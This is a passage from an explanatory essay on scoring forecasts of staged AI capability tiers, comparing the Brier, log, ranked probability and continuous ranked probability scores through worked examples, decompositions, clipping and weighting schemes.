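Suppose one forecaster gave a model a 1% chance of reaching Critical, another gave it 0.1%, and the model reached it. On the yes/no question, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Each time the probability is divided by ten, the log score rises by another 2.3, without limit, while the Brier score can't go above 1.

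Expected scores show the same contrast. If the true chance is 1%, reporting 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, the same penalty as reporting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The log score penalizes the same understatement as much as reporting about 58% when the true chance is 50%. A forecaster judged by the Brier score therefore has little reason to work out whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, even though the answer could matter a great deal for safeguards.

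The difference comes from how each score weights decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% as much as the harm it would prevent. It is worth having if the probability of that harm is above a threshold of 1%. Every proper score for yes/no forecasts amounts to an average of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and the log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). Under the log score, a threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%.

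A forecaster who assigns zero probability to a stage that then occurs gets an infinite log score, and no number of good forecasts can bring the average down. Less extreme mistakes can also greatly worsen the log score. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. One person, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, ranked third on the Brier score but last on the log score.

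Researchers disagree about whether this severity is a strength. Merkle and Steyvers cite David Johnstone, who defends it by comparing the forecaster to a gambler with logarithmic utility for wealth. Such a gambler never accepts a risk of losing everything, which is what would happen if they bet nothing on the outcome that occurs. Selten considers it a defect that one mistake can outweigh everything else. Both arguments apply to AI tiers. Anyone who took a 0% chance of Critical literally would refuse even the smallest precaution against it, so a heavy penalty makes sense. But if a survey accepts only whole percentages, a forecast of 0% may be a belief of 0.4% rounded down.

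### Clipping

Scorers usually avoid infinite scores by *clipping*, which means replacing any probability below a floor, such as 1%, with the floor. On a yes/no question they also need a ceiling, in this case 99%. An honest report still has the best expected score, but other reports can tie with it. Someone who believes 0.1% gets the same score for reporting 0.1%, 0% or 1%. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and forecasters gain nothing from estimating risks below the floor more precisely.

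Clipping does more damage when there are several stages, because it can make the log score improper even when every honest probability is above the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and a forecaster believes 0.02, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.48. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected log score of 0.861, where lower is better. If the forecaster reports 0, 0, 0.50 and 0.50 instead, the scorer raises both zeros to 0.01 and the expected score improves to 0.850. The forecaster gains because the clipped probabilities add up to 1.02 instead of 1.

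The organiser can avoid this by refusing any forecast that gives a stage less than 1%. The log score then stays strictly proper for everyone whose beliefs meet that requirement. Alternatively, the scorer can clip each gate's conditional pass probability to between 1% and 99% and add up the gates' scores. Each gate is a yes/no question, so honest reports still get the best expected score.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a constant share of outcomes is recorded wrongly, a forecaster can also get a better log score by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true ones. For instance, if 2% of results are recorded the wrong way round, a gate that a model is certain to fail still has a 2% chance of being recorded as a pass, so the best forecast is 2%.

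### Why averages from different question sets can't be compared

A low average Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If an event happens with frequency b, a forecaster who always reports b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That comes to 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0475 for one that happens 5% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even ones, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the even ones from 0.25 to 0.15, and looks better with an average of about 0.10. Perfect knowledge of the rare events improves the score by only 0.0475 per question, less than the 0.10 gained through modest skill on the even ones. The log score has the same problem in a milder form.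 Forecasting the base rate scores 0.199 on the rare events and 0.693 on the even ones, so the rare questions offer 29% as much room for improvement, compared with 19% under the Brier score.

What counts as a good Brier score depends on the base rates, which can vary widely between AI milestones. If 90% of models stay below High, 8% reach High and 2% reach Critical, a forecaster who reports those figures every time has an expected score of 0.18. If the three stages are equally common, the same strategy has an expected score of 0.67. An average of 0.30 would be poor in the first case and impressive in the second. The number of stages also affects the score. A forecaster who gives every stage equal probability scores 0.67 on a three-stage scale and 0.75 on a four-stage scale.

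Gneiting and Raftery therefore say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same cases. Skill scores, which divide by a baseline's average score, adjust for some of the difference in difficulty. However, they are generally improper even when the original score is proper, because the baseline's average depends on the outcomes. Forecasters have less room to exploit this as the number of forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it keeps the score proper, because the forecaster's reports can't change the amount subtracted.

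### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines the difficulty of the questions with two qualities of the forecaster. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the three in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For yes/no questions, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability *f* into a group. Let *g* be the share of events in that group that happened, and let *b* be the share across all groups. Then

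average Brier score = average of (f − g)² − average of (g − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each group counts in proportion to its size. The terms are called *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*.

Reliability measures calibration, and despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the groups, so it is closely related to discrimination, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. The earlier example, in which six of ten models pass a gate, shows how the terms work.

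| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for every model | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 for the six that passed, 0.20 for the four that failed | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The second forecaster's whole score comes from poor calibration. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains each term as a difference between two scores. If a judge replaced each 0.30 with 1 and each 0.20 with 0, the actual outcomes in the two groups, the Brier score would fall from 0.31 to 0, and the size of that fall is the reliability term. Resolution is the difference between the base-rate forecast's score of 0.24 and the corrected score of 0.

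The distinction between reliability and resolution matters in practice because, as Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can repair reliability but can't improve resolution. Brier found an example in a set of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more, but rain was more frequent when the forecasts were higher. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

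A forecast can also be better despite being less well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win when the forecast was 10%. Their Brier score is still better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in reliability.

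A similar split exists for the log score, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to proper scores in general. With few forecasts, though, the terms can mislead badly. If a forecaster gives each of the ten models a different probability, every group contains one model and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Resolution is then 0.24, the maximum, even if the forecaster picked the numbers at random. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that a split calculated from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

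Staged forecasts make such small groups more likely because two models rarely get the same probabilities for all four stages. An evaluator can form larger groups by taking one gate at a time and sorting the reach probabilities into broad bands, such as 0 to 20%. The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because forecasts within a band differ.

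## How does the ranked probability score take the order of stages into account?

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) breaks the tie between forecasts A and B by scoring their reach probabilities instead of their stage probabilities. The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969 for forecasts of ranked weather categories. According to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), a talk on the score's history, Epstein started from utility theory, the mathematics of how people value the outcomes of their decisions. Allan Murphy compared it with the Brier score in 1970. The RPS became much more important with ensemble forecasting, in which meteorologists run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points to get probabilities for almost any variable.

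### A Brier score for every gate

Let r(k) be the reach probability of gate k, and let o(k) be 1 if the model passed at least k gates and 0 if it did not. Then

RPS = sum over all gates of (r(k) − o(k))².

Each term is the Brier score of a forecast of whether the model will pass at least gate k. In the running example, the model passes two gates and fails the third.

| Gate | Result | Forecast A | Forecast B |
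|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 |
| 2 | Passed | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.1600 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.1600 |
| 3 | Failed | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100 | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100 |
| RPS | | 0.1725 | 0.2925 |

The whole difference of 0.12 comes from gate 1, the only gate on which the two forecasters disagree. A would beat B by the same 0.12 if the model passed one gate or all three, and would lose by 0.48 if it passed none. Every model's result therefore gives some evidence about which forecaster predicts gate 1 better. Under the Brier score, only models that stop after zero or one gate give A and B different scores.

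Some authors add up the probabilities from the lowest stage instead, as the scoringrules documentation does. This gives the probability of stopping before each gate, which is 1 minus the reach probability, so the squared gaps are the same. Others divide the total by the number of gates to keep the score between 0 and 1.

If a forecaster is certain of one stage, the RPS is the number of gates between that stage and the true one. Astra's cybersecurity tier turned out to be Critical, so a forecaster certain it would be High would have scored 1, and a forecaster certain it would be below High would have scored 2.

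For other forecasts, the RPS is the average distance from the true stage minus a correction for spread:

RPS = E|X − s| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here, s is the true stage, and X and X′ are two stages drawn independently from the forecast. For A, the average distance from X to s is 0.55 gates, and half the average distance between X and X′ is 0.3775. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.1725 again. For B, the figures are 0.85 and 0.5575, which give 0.2925.

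The correction for spread makes honest reporting worthwhile. If the score were only the average distance, a forecaster who believed A's probabilities would expect a worse score from reporting them (0.755) than from claiming to be certain of two gates (0.55). With the correction, the expected score for the honest report falls to 0.3775, while the expected score for claiming certainty stays at 0.55.

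### Strict propriety and the two-outcome case

The general proof repeats the one for the Brier score at each gate. If a forecaster believes the reach probabilities q(k) but reports r(k), then

expected RPS = sum of (r(k) − q(k))² + sum of q(k)(1 − q(k)).

Only the first sum depends on the report, and it is zero only if every reported reach probability equals the believed one. Since the reach probabilities determine the stage probabilities, any other forecast has a higher expected RPS, so the RPS is strictly proper. Someone who believes A but reports B raises their expected RPS by 0.3² = 0.09.

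Someone who believes B but reports A pays the same penalty. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, places the RPS and the Brier score in a family called *kernel scores*, all of which have this symmetry. (Selten's proof that only the Brier score has it also assumes that relabelling the stages leaves the score unchanged, which isn't true of the RPS.)

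Krüger also shows that, under any kernel score, the average of several forecasts scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, by an amount that depends on how much they disagree. Averaging A and B gives reach probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 and an RPS of 0.21, which is better than the 0.2325 average of their two scores.

With only two stages there is one gate, and the RPS is the same as the yes/no Brier score. In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, Guan and Tung (2026) forecast the results of video game maps, each of which has a winner and a loser. They report an RPS of 0.2261 for their model on held-out games, which is also its Brier score. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The RPS and Brier score would differ for a best-of-three series, which has four ordered results (2–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–2).

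### Gates the model never attempted

The RPS counts every gate above the true stage as not passed, even if the model never attempted it, while the log score leaves those gates out.

In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, suppose again that a forecaster gives every step a 95% chance and the model completes exactly 11. The RPS is 3.52, and steps 13 to 32 account for 2.36 of it. The forecaster had given the model a 19% chance of finishing the attack and a higher chance of reaching each earlier step, and the RPS penalizes all of these forecasts. This is appropriate for scoring forecasts of how far the model will get, but an evaluator who wants to know how well the forecaster judged individual steps should use the conditional probabilities. If an evaluator didn't test the later steps, someone also has to decide whether to record them as "not passed".

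### Ranges of dates and quantities

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open has a special scoring rule for questions whose answers come in order. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, these are most often questions with three or more ranges of dates or quantities, such as the price of a barrel of oil. The site adopted the rule because its usual Brier score gives no credit for "near-misses", so a forecaster who picked the wrong range because of a rounding error would score no better than one who was wrong by a factor of ten.

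In AI Digest's survey, for example, the result on the FrontierMath question was 40.7%. Suppose the survey had offered four ranges: below 20%, 20% to 40%, 40% to 60%, and above 60%. A forecaster who expected 39% and put all their probability on the second range would have been wrong by less than two percentage points but would have received the worst possible Brier score, 2. A forecaster who was certain the result would be below 20% would have received the same score.

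Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give a formula for ordered questions like these. They applied it to data from a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, in which Good Judgment Open's predecessor, the Good Judgment Project, competed. Their ordered Brier score is the RPS divided by the number of cut-offs between the ranges:

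ordered Brier score = RPS / (number of ranges − 1).

In the FrontierMath example, the forecaster who expected 39% would score 1/3 and the one who expected less than 20% would score 2/3. In the running example, A would score 0.0575 and B 0.0975. Good Judgment Open's usual Brier score counts the squared gap for both "yes" and "no". If the site does the same at every cut-off, its ordered scores are twice as large as these.

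The division stops questions with many ranges from dominating an average. Without it, a question with five ranges could cost a forecaster up to 4 points and a yes/no question only 1. Merkle and Hartman had data on 76 questions, 21% of them ordered, and wanted each question to count equally. Dividing by the number of ranges minus one does not affect propriety, because that number is fixed before anyone makes a forecast. (The number of gates a model attempts, by contrast, depends on the outcome.)

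The ordered score is a series of yes/no Brier scores, so Merkle and Hartman could also include ordered questions when they split a forecaster's average score into calibration and discrimination. An evaluator can do the same for staged milestones by splitting each gate's score this way and adding up the results.

### An experiment with medical images

Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, tested whether the RPS identifies the forecasts that are furthest from the true grade in the ordering. He trained neural networks to grade the severity of a heart-valve condition (three grades) and an eye disease (five grades) from medical images. He then ranked the test forecasts from worst to best under each score and removed the worst ones step by step. If a score identifies serious errors, the remaining predictions should quickly come to agree better with the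 true grades.

Galdran measured agreement with a statistic that penalises errors more the further they are from the true grade. He summarised the improvement as an area under a curve, where higher is better.

| Score used to remove forecasts | Heart valve | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 13.46 | 17.36 |
| Log | 13.56 | 17.44 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 17.81 |

The RPS did best on both tasks. This is partly because the measure of agreement also depends on distance, but the result confirms that the choice of score affects which errors an evaluator notices. On the eye images, the forecast with the worst RPS gave most of its probability to grade 5 when the true grade was 1, while the forecast with the worst log score predicted grade 2 for an image of grade 1. Galdran also criticises the RPS for favouring symmetric forecasts, which is one of several objections to rewarding closeness.

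### The continuous version

For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as a benchmark score, every possible value can serve as a threshold. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes the yes/no Brier score at each threshold and integrates over all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the score to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler and report that it is the most popular score for numerical variables in meteorology. The score is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean.

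The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. On the FrontierMath question, a forecaster certain of 40% would have scored 0.7 percentage points. One who spread their probability evenly between 30% and 50% would have scored 1.7, and one who spread it between 20% and 60% would have scored 3.3. The first forecaster did best because the result was so close to 40%. If the result had been 25%, the certain forecaster would have scored 15 and the one with the widest range 9.0.

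The CRPS scores a full forecast of an arrival date in the same way, with the result in months or years. It needs no cut-offs, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose two people forecast the length of task that a model will be able to complete, one saying 8 hours and the other 30, and the answer turns out to be 16. The errors are 8 and 14 hours, so the first forecaster did better. In doublings, the usual scale for this trend, the errors are 1 and 0.91, so the second did better. The log score doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale shifts both forecasters' scores by the same amount.

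### Gates that pass together

The RPS gives every gate the same weight. If two gates almost always have the same result, the score in effect counts a single step twice.

Suppose an evaluator adds a gate right after gate 1 in the running example, and every model that passes gate 1 also passes the new gate. All the forecasters know this, so they give both gates the same reach probability and give zero probability to the new stage, where a model passes gate 1 but fails the new gate. Forecaster G joins A and B, with reach probabilities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10 for the original gates.

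| | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, original three gates | 0.1725 | 0.2925 | 0.1625 |
| RPS, with the extra gate | 0.1750 | 0.4150 | 0.2250 |
| RPS divided by gates, original three | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| RPS divided by gates, with the extra gate | 0.044 | 0.104 | 0.056 |
| Brier score, either way | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.235 |
| Log score, either way | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

G beats A on the original scale but loses after the change, although no forecast about the model has changed and the new gate adds no information. Dividing by the number of gates keeps the scores in the same range but doesn't fix this, because gate 1 and its twin now make up half the average, whereas gate 1 alone used to make up a third. The Brier and log scores stay the same because they depend on the stage probabilities, and the only new stage has a probability of zero and never occurs. These scores could change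 too if a forecaster didn't know the two gates were linked and gave the new stage some probability.

Real scales can have the same problem in a milder form. An RPS based on ExploitBench's 16 capability flags would give more weight to tiers with many flags, while one based on its five tiers would weight each tier boundary equally. In a 32-step attack, if models that get past step 11 almost always reach step 20, then the nine gates from step 12 to step 20 almost always have the same outcome. An evaluator could check past results for such overlap before choosing the gates.

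### Giving dangerous gates more weight

An evaluator can replace the equal weights with chosen ones:

weighted RPS = sum over all gates of w(k) × (r(k) − o(k))².

A false report now raises the expected score by the sum of w(k) × (r(k) − q(k))², so the score is still strictly proper if every weight is positive and fixed in advance. If one gate has a weight of zero, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters can change their forecast for that gate without affecting their score.

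Weights that depend on the outcome can make the score improper. Suppose an evaluator triples a gate's weight whenever the model passes it, because the evaluator considers missing a dangerous capability worse than a false alarm. A forecaster who believes the chance of a pass is 10% would then get the best expected score by reporting 25%. The evaluator can emphasise dangerous capabilities without creating this incentive by tripling the gate's weight whether or not the model passes.

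Choosing weights amounts to deciding how far apart the stages are. The weighted RPS equals the CRPS for stages placed along a line, where each gate's weight is the distance between the stages on either side. Equal weights put below High, High and Critical at 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 1 and 5 put them at 0, 1 and 6, so a forecaster who was certain of High scores 1 if the model turns out to be below High and 5 if it turns out to be Critical. OpenAI's tiers have no natural distances, so the weights have to be based on something else, such as the stakes of the decision that each gate triggers. Weights can also correct for duplicate gates. If gate 1 and its duplicate each get half a point, all three forecasters get their original scores.

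Large weights make the average depend heavily on a few outcomes. As with the Brier score, reporting 0.1% when the true chance of Critical is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected RPS. A weight of 100 on the Critical gate would raise this to 0.008, about the same as the unweighted penalty for reporting 41% when the true chance is 50%. But with that weight, a single model that reached Critical would add about 98 points to the score of a forecaster who had said 1%, and almost 100 to the score of one who had said 0.1%.

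The *ranked logarithmic score*, which the scoringrules documentation also describes, is another way to make the score more sensitive to small probabilities. It adds up the yes/no log scores of the reach probabilities instead of their Brier scores. A scores 0.67 and B scores 1.05, so it also breaks their tie. Like the ordinary log score, it becomes infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens, and like the RPS, it counts duplicate gates twice.

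For a continuous outcome, the weights become a function inside the CRPS integral. An evaluator who cares only about FrontierMath scores above 50% can set the weight to 1 above that threshold and 0 below it. This has the same effect as replacing every lower value with 50%, in the forecast and the outcome, before calculating the score. Since the result was 40.7%, the forecaster who spread their probability between 30% and 50% would score 0, and the one whose range went up to 60% would score 0.2. The first forecaster could rearrange their probabilities below 50% without changing their score, so this score is proper but not strictly proper.

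### Measuring against a baseline distribution

The weights can also come from a baseline forecast. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, constructed families of strictly proper scores that take account of order and measure a forecast's value relative to a chosen baseline distribution. They extended the existing power and pseudospherical families. The power family includes the Brier and log scores. The pseudospherical family generalises a score that divides the probability of the true outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

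The quadratic member of the power family shows how a baseline works. Let b(k) be the baseline's reach probability for gate k. With lower scores better, and leaving out a constant factor, each gate contributes

((r(k) − o(k))² − (b(k) − o(k))²) / (b(k)(1 − b(k))).

The numerator is the forecaster's Brier score minus the baseline's, so a forecaster who repeats the baseline scores 0, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the baseline. The denominator gives more weight to gates where the baseline gives a probability near 0 or 1. The score remains proper after the subtraction and division because the evaluator fixes the baseline's probabilities in advance and the denominator, unlike that of an ordinary skill score, depends only on those probabilities.

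If a baseline gives 90% to below High, 8% to High and 2% to Critical, its reach probabilities are 0.10 for High and 0.02 for Critical. These give the High gate a weight of 11 and the Critical gate a weight of 51. A forecaster with evidence that a new model is unusually strong might give reach probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10.

| True stage | RPS minus the baseline's RPS | Score relative to the baseline |
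|---|---|---|
| Below High | 0.09 | 1.38 |
| High | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Critical | −0.47 | −11.23 |

Both measures reward the forecaster if the model reaches High or Critical. On the plain difference, the reward for Critical is about one and a half times the reward for High. Relative to the baseline, it is almost four times as large, because the forecaster gave Critical a 10% probability, five times the baseline's 2%. If the baseline was right, the forecaster would score 0.77 on average, which is worse than the baseline's 0.

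The same formula shows that the plain RPS, which weights all gates equally, ranks forecasters as this score would with a baseline of 0.50 at every gate. That baseline puts half its probability on the lowest stage and half on the highest, with none in between, and few people would choose it for AI tiers.

Measuring log scores against a baseline does not change the ranking of forecasters, because it subtracts the same amount, the baseline's log score, from every forecaster's score.

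The quadratic version also doesn't work with a baseline that is certain about any gate, because b(k)(1 − b(k)) would be zero. A "no change" forecast that puts all its probability on High is certain about both gates, so an evaluator would first have to move some probability to the other two stages, for example by using the share of past models that changed tier.

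## Should a forecaster get credit for a near miss?

Two people forecast the tier that a developer will assign to a new model. Forecast C gives 35% to below High, 30% to High and 35% to Critical. Forecast D rules out below High and gives 45% to High and 55% to Critical. The model turns out to be High. (These are new forecasts, unrelated to Forecasters C and D in the rank correlation example.)

| | Forecast C | Forecast D | Better score |
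|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.245 | 0.3025 | C |
| Log score | 1.204 | 0.799 | D |
| Brier score | 0.735 | 0.605 | D |

D gave the true tier one and a half times as much probability as C did. C still gets the better RPS because the errors at each gate are squared. C was off by 0.35 at both gates, so its squared errors are 0.1225 each and add up to 0.245. D was exactly right at the High gate but off by 0.55 at the Critical gate, so its squared errors add up to 0.3025.

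The RPS is *sensitive to distance*: it penalises probability placed on a stage more the further that stage is from the true one. The log score is local, so it depends only on the probability placed on the true stage. The Brier score is neither sensitive to distance nor local.

Distance alone doesn't explain why C scores better than D, since both wrong tiers are one gate away from High and D put less probability on them. A forecast is guaranteed a better RPS than another only if its reach probabilities are at least as close to the outcome at every gate, and closer at one or more. In the running example, forecast A meets this condition against forecast B, but neither C nor D meets it against the other. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein showed in 1970 that the RPS is sensitive to distance, but Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that he used a restrictive definition of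 distance. Staël von Holstein himself noted that the RPS isn't sensitive to distance under a different definition.

### The case for distance

Much of the argument has been about football. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argue that football results are like temperatures, not lottery numbers. If tomorrow's temperature is 10 degrees, a prediction of 9 is much better than a prediction of 49, but if the winning lottery number is 10, the two predictions are equally bad. In football, when the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal for a draw and two for a win, so a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is.

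They found nine earlier studies that scored probabilistic football forecasts, but none of them used a measure that took this order into account. They then made up five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and said which forecast a good score should favour. Of the scores they compared, only the RPS favoured the forecast they had chosen in all five matches.

One of their pairs works like A and B. The home team wins, and both forecasts gave that 60%, but one gave 30% to a draw and 10% to an away win, while the other gave 10% to a draw and 30% to an away win. In the most controversial pair, the home team also wins. The first forecast gave 50% to a home win, 45% to a draw and 5% to an away win, and the second gave 55%, 10% and 35%. Constantinou and Fenton favour the first, although it gave less probability to the home win. They imagine a gambler who wants to bet that the home team won't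 lose, which the first forecast put at 95% and the second at only 65%.

Meteorologists had made similar recommendations much earlier. Wheatcroft's *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) reports that Allan Murphy advised using the RPS at least alongside the Brier score when outcomes are ordered.

### Decisions at each gate

The gambler's bet depends on one gate, as do many decisions about AI models. Suppose a safeguard is useful only if a model passes a given gate, and it costs a share *t* of the harm it would then prevent. Someone who trusts a reach probability *r* adopts the safeguard if *r* is greater than *t*. If they adopt it and the model fails the gate, they have wasted *t*. If they don't adopt it and the model passes, they suffer the harm but save the cost, for a net loss of 1 − *t*.

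Suppose many users have values of *t* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model passes, users with *t* above *r* lose 1 − *t* each, which averages (1 − *r*)²/2 over all users. If it fails, users with *t* below *r* lose *t* each, which averages *r*²/2 over all users. In both cases, the average loss is half the squared gap at that gate. With one such group at every gate, the average losses add up to half the RPS.

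This explains the result for C and D. At the High gate, C's forecast of 65% leads the 35% of users with the most expensive safeguards to go without them, and they lose 0.175 each on average. At the Critical gate, D's forecast of 55% leads an extra 20% of users to adopt safeguards they turn out not to need, and they lose 0.45 each on average. D misleads fewer users than C, but they lose more on average.

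The argument depends on costs being evenly spread. If every safeguard costs less than 35% of the harm it prevents, everyone makes the same decisions under C as under D, so the difference between their RPSs doesn't matter.

### The case for locality

Wheatcroft objects to judging two forecasts by a single result. Constantinou and Fenton consider a match in which the first forecast gives a home win 100% and the second gives it 90%. They favour the first because the home team wins. But if the true chance was 90%, the second forecast was better, and over many such matches the first would eventually give zero probability to a result that happened.

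Wheatcroft also argues that we learn very little from a result about the probabilities of the other results. If the home team wins, nobody learns whether a draw was more likely than an away win, so there is no basis for rewarding a forecaster who thought it was. There is a basis for rewarding a higher probability on the actual result, because it would have left people better prepared. He therefore recommends the log score.

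He replies to the betting example that a gambler who cares only about whether the home team loses should score that yes/no forecast separately. A forecaster could be good at predicting away wins but poor at telling home wins from draws. This is sound advice for one gambler, but if different users act on different gates, scoring each gate separately and adding the scores gives the RPS.

The published version of the controversial pair is much closer, with 57%, 33% and 10% against 60%, 20% and 20%. The first forecast scores only slightly better on the RPS, 0.195 to 0.200, and moving three percentage points of its probability from the draw to the away win would reverse the order. Wheatcroft also finds it odd that the first forecast would score better even if the home team were certain to win. Its advantage would come from probability placed on a draw that could not happen.

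Du adds that differences in log scores are easy to interpret. An average difference of 0.69, or one bit, means that one forecaster typically gave twice as much probability to what happened. C and D differ by 0.405, which is a factor of 1.5. A difference of 0.0575 in RPS has no comparable meaning unless the scorer assumes something about users' costs.

### How quickly each score finds the better forecaster

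Wheatcroft tested the scores in two simulations. The first used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, he randomly chose one of the two forecasts as the true probabilities and drew a result from it. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and an imperfect one reported the other forecast. He counted how often each score ranked the perfect forecaster higher after a given number of matches.

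The log score generally did best. The RPS did particularly badly on the pair of forecasts that differed only in how they split 40% between a draw and an away win, and extra matches improved its performance only slightly.

In the second, more realistic simulation, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English matches into probabilities, drew one set at random as the truth, and paired it with a similar set. When the average gap between the paired probabilities was at most 2.5 percentage points, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With looser limits of 5 and 10 points, the log score still tended to do significantly better than the Brier score and the RPS, which were generally about equal.

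A result from statistical theory largely explains these findings. The probability a forecaster gave to a whole series of results is the product of the probabilities they gave to each one. The ratio of two forecasters' products is called the *likelihood ratio*, and its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores. If one forecaster's total is lower by 3, they gave the whole series about 20 times the probability that the other did.

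In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if one of two candidate distributions is exactly true, a test based on this ratio is the most powerful possible, meaning that no other test with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to detect the truth. It follows that if the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, choosing the one with the better total log score minimizes the chance of a mistake. Wheatcroft's first simulation meets these conditions exactly, so another score could have beaten the log score only by luck or through the treatment of ties.

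The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten models attempt the three gates, and either A's or B's probabilities are exactly right for all of them. The chances of picking the right forecaster, counting a tie as half a correct pick, are as follows.

| Score | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log or Brier score | 95% | 95% |
| RPS | 95% | 83% |

The RPS does worse because it reacts to uninformative results. A and B gave the same probability to passing two gates and the same probability to passing three, so neither result helps show which of them is right. The RPS still moves 0.12 in A's favour each time, because A's forecast was closer at gate 1. B's higher conditional pass probability at gate 2 offset this, but the RPS doesn't use conditional probabilities.

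### When both forecasters are wrong

In practice, neither forecaster will have exactly the right probabilities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that the likelihood test loses only a little power if one of the two forecasts is nearly right. If both are far off, the theorem no longer applies, and the scores may disagree no matter how much data there is.

Suppose the true chances for a certain kind of model are 5% below High, 15% High and 80% Critical. One forecaster says 40%, 10% and 50%, and another says 5%, 55% and 40%.

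| | True chance | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or above | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Critical | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Expected log score | | 0.946 | 0.973 |
| Expected RPS | | 0.420 | 0.368 |

The first forecaster gets the better log score, having been ten points closer on Critical. But the second was exactly right about High or above, where the first was off by 35 points, and so gets the better RPS. More data would only make these rankings more certain. Anyone who has to decide on safeguards at both thresholds would probably prefer the second forecaster, but someone who cares only about Critical should prefer the first.

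Wheatcroft's simulations don't cover this situation, which he leaves for future work. *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulates it twice for a continuous outcome, using a normal distribution and one with a longer upper tail. In each case, the outcomes came from one distribution, one forecaster used the other, and a second forecaster used an even mixture of the two. The mixture has the better expected score under every proper scoring rule. With 100 observations from the long-tailed distribution, a significance test identified the better forecaster more often when it used the CRPS, the continuous version of the RPS, than when it used the log score.

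This result was the exception among the paper's simulations, and the log score did very well when one forecaster was exactly right. But the exception shows that the log score does not always have an advantage.

### Forecasts with two peaks

Du mainly objects that the CRPS gives a forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecaster thought that value was nearly impossible. In one of his examples, two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape, but one lies further to the right. When the outcome falls between the peaks of one forecast and on a peak of the other, the CRPS gives the first a better score. He calls such results "unfortunate".

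The RPS can do the same with tiers. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to below High, 0% to High and 50% to Critical. The probability of reaching at least High and the probability of reaching Critical are then both 0.50, so the RPS is 0.50 whatever happens. If the model turns out to be High, this forecaster scores slightly better than one who gave 29% to High and 71% to Critical, whose RPS is 0.504. The log score would be infinite for the first forecaster and 1.24 for the second.

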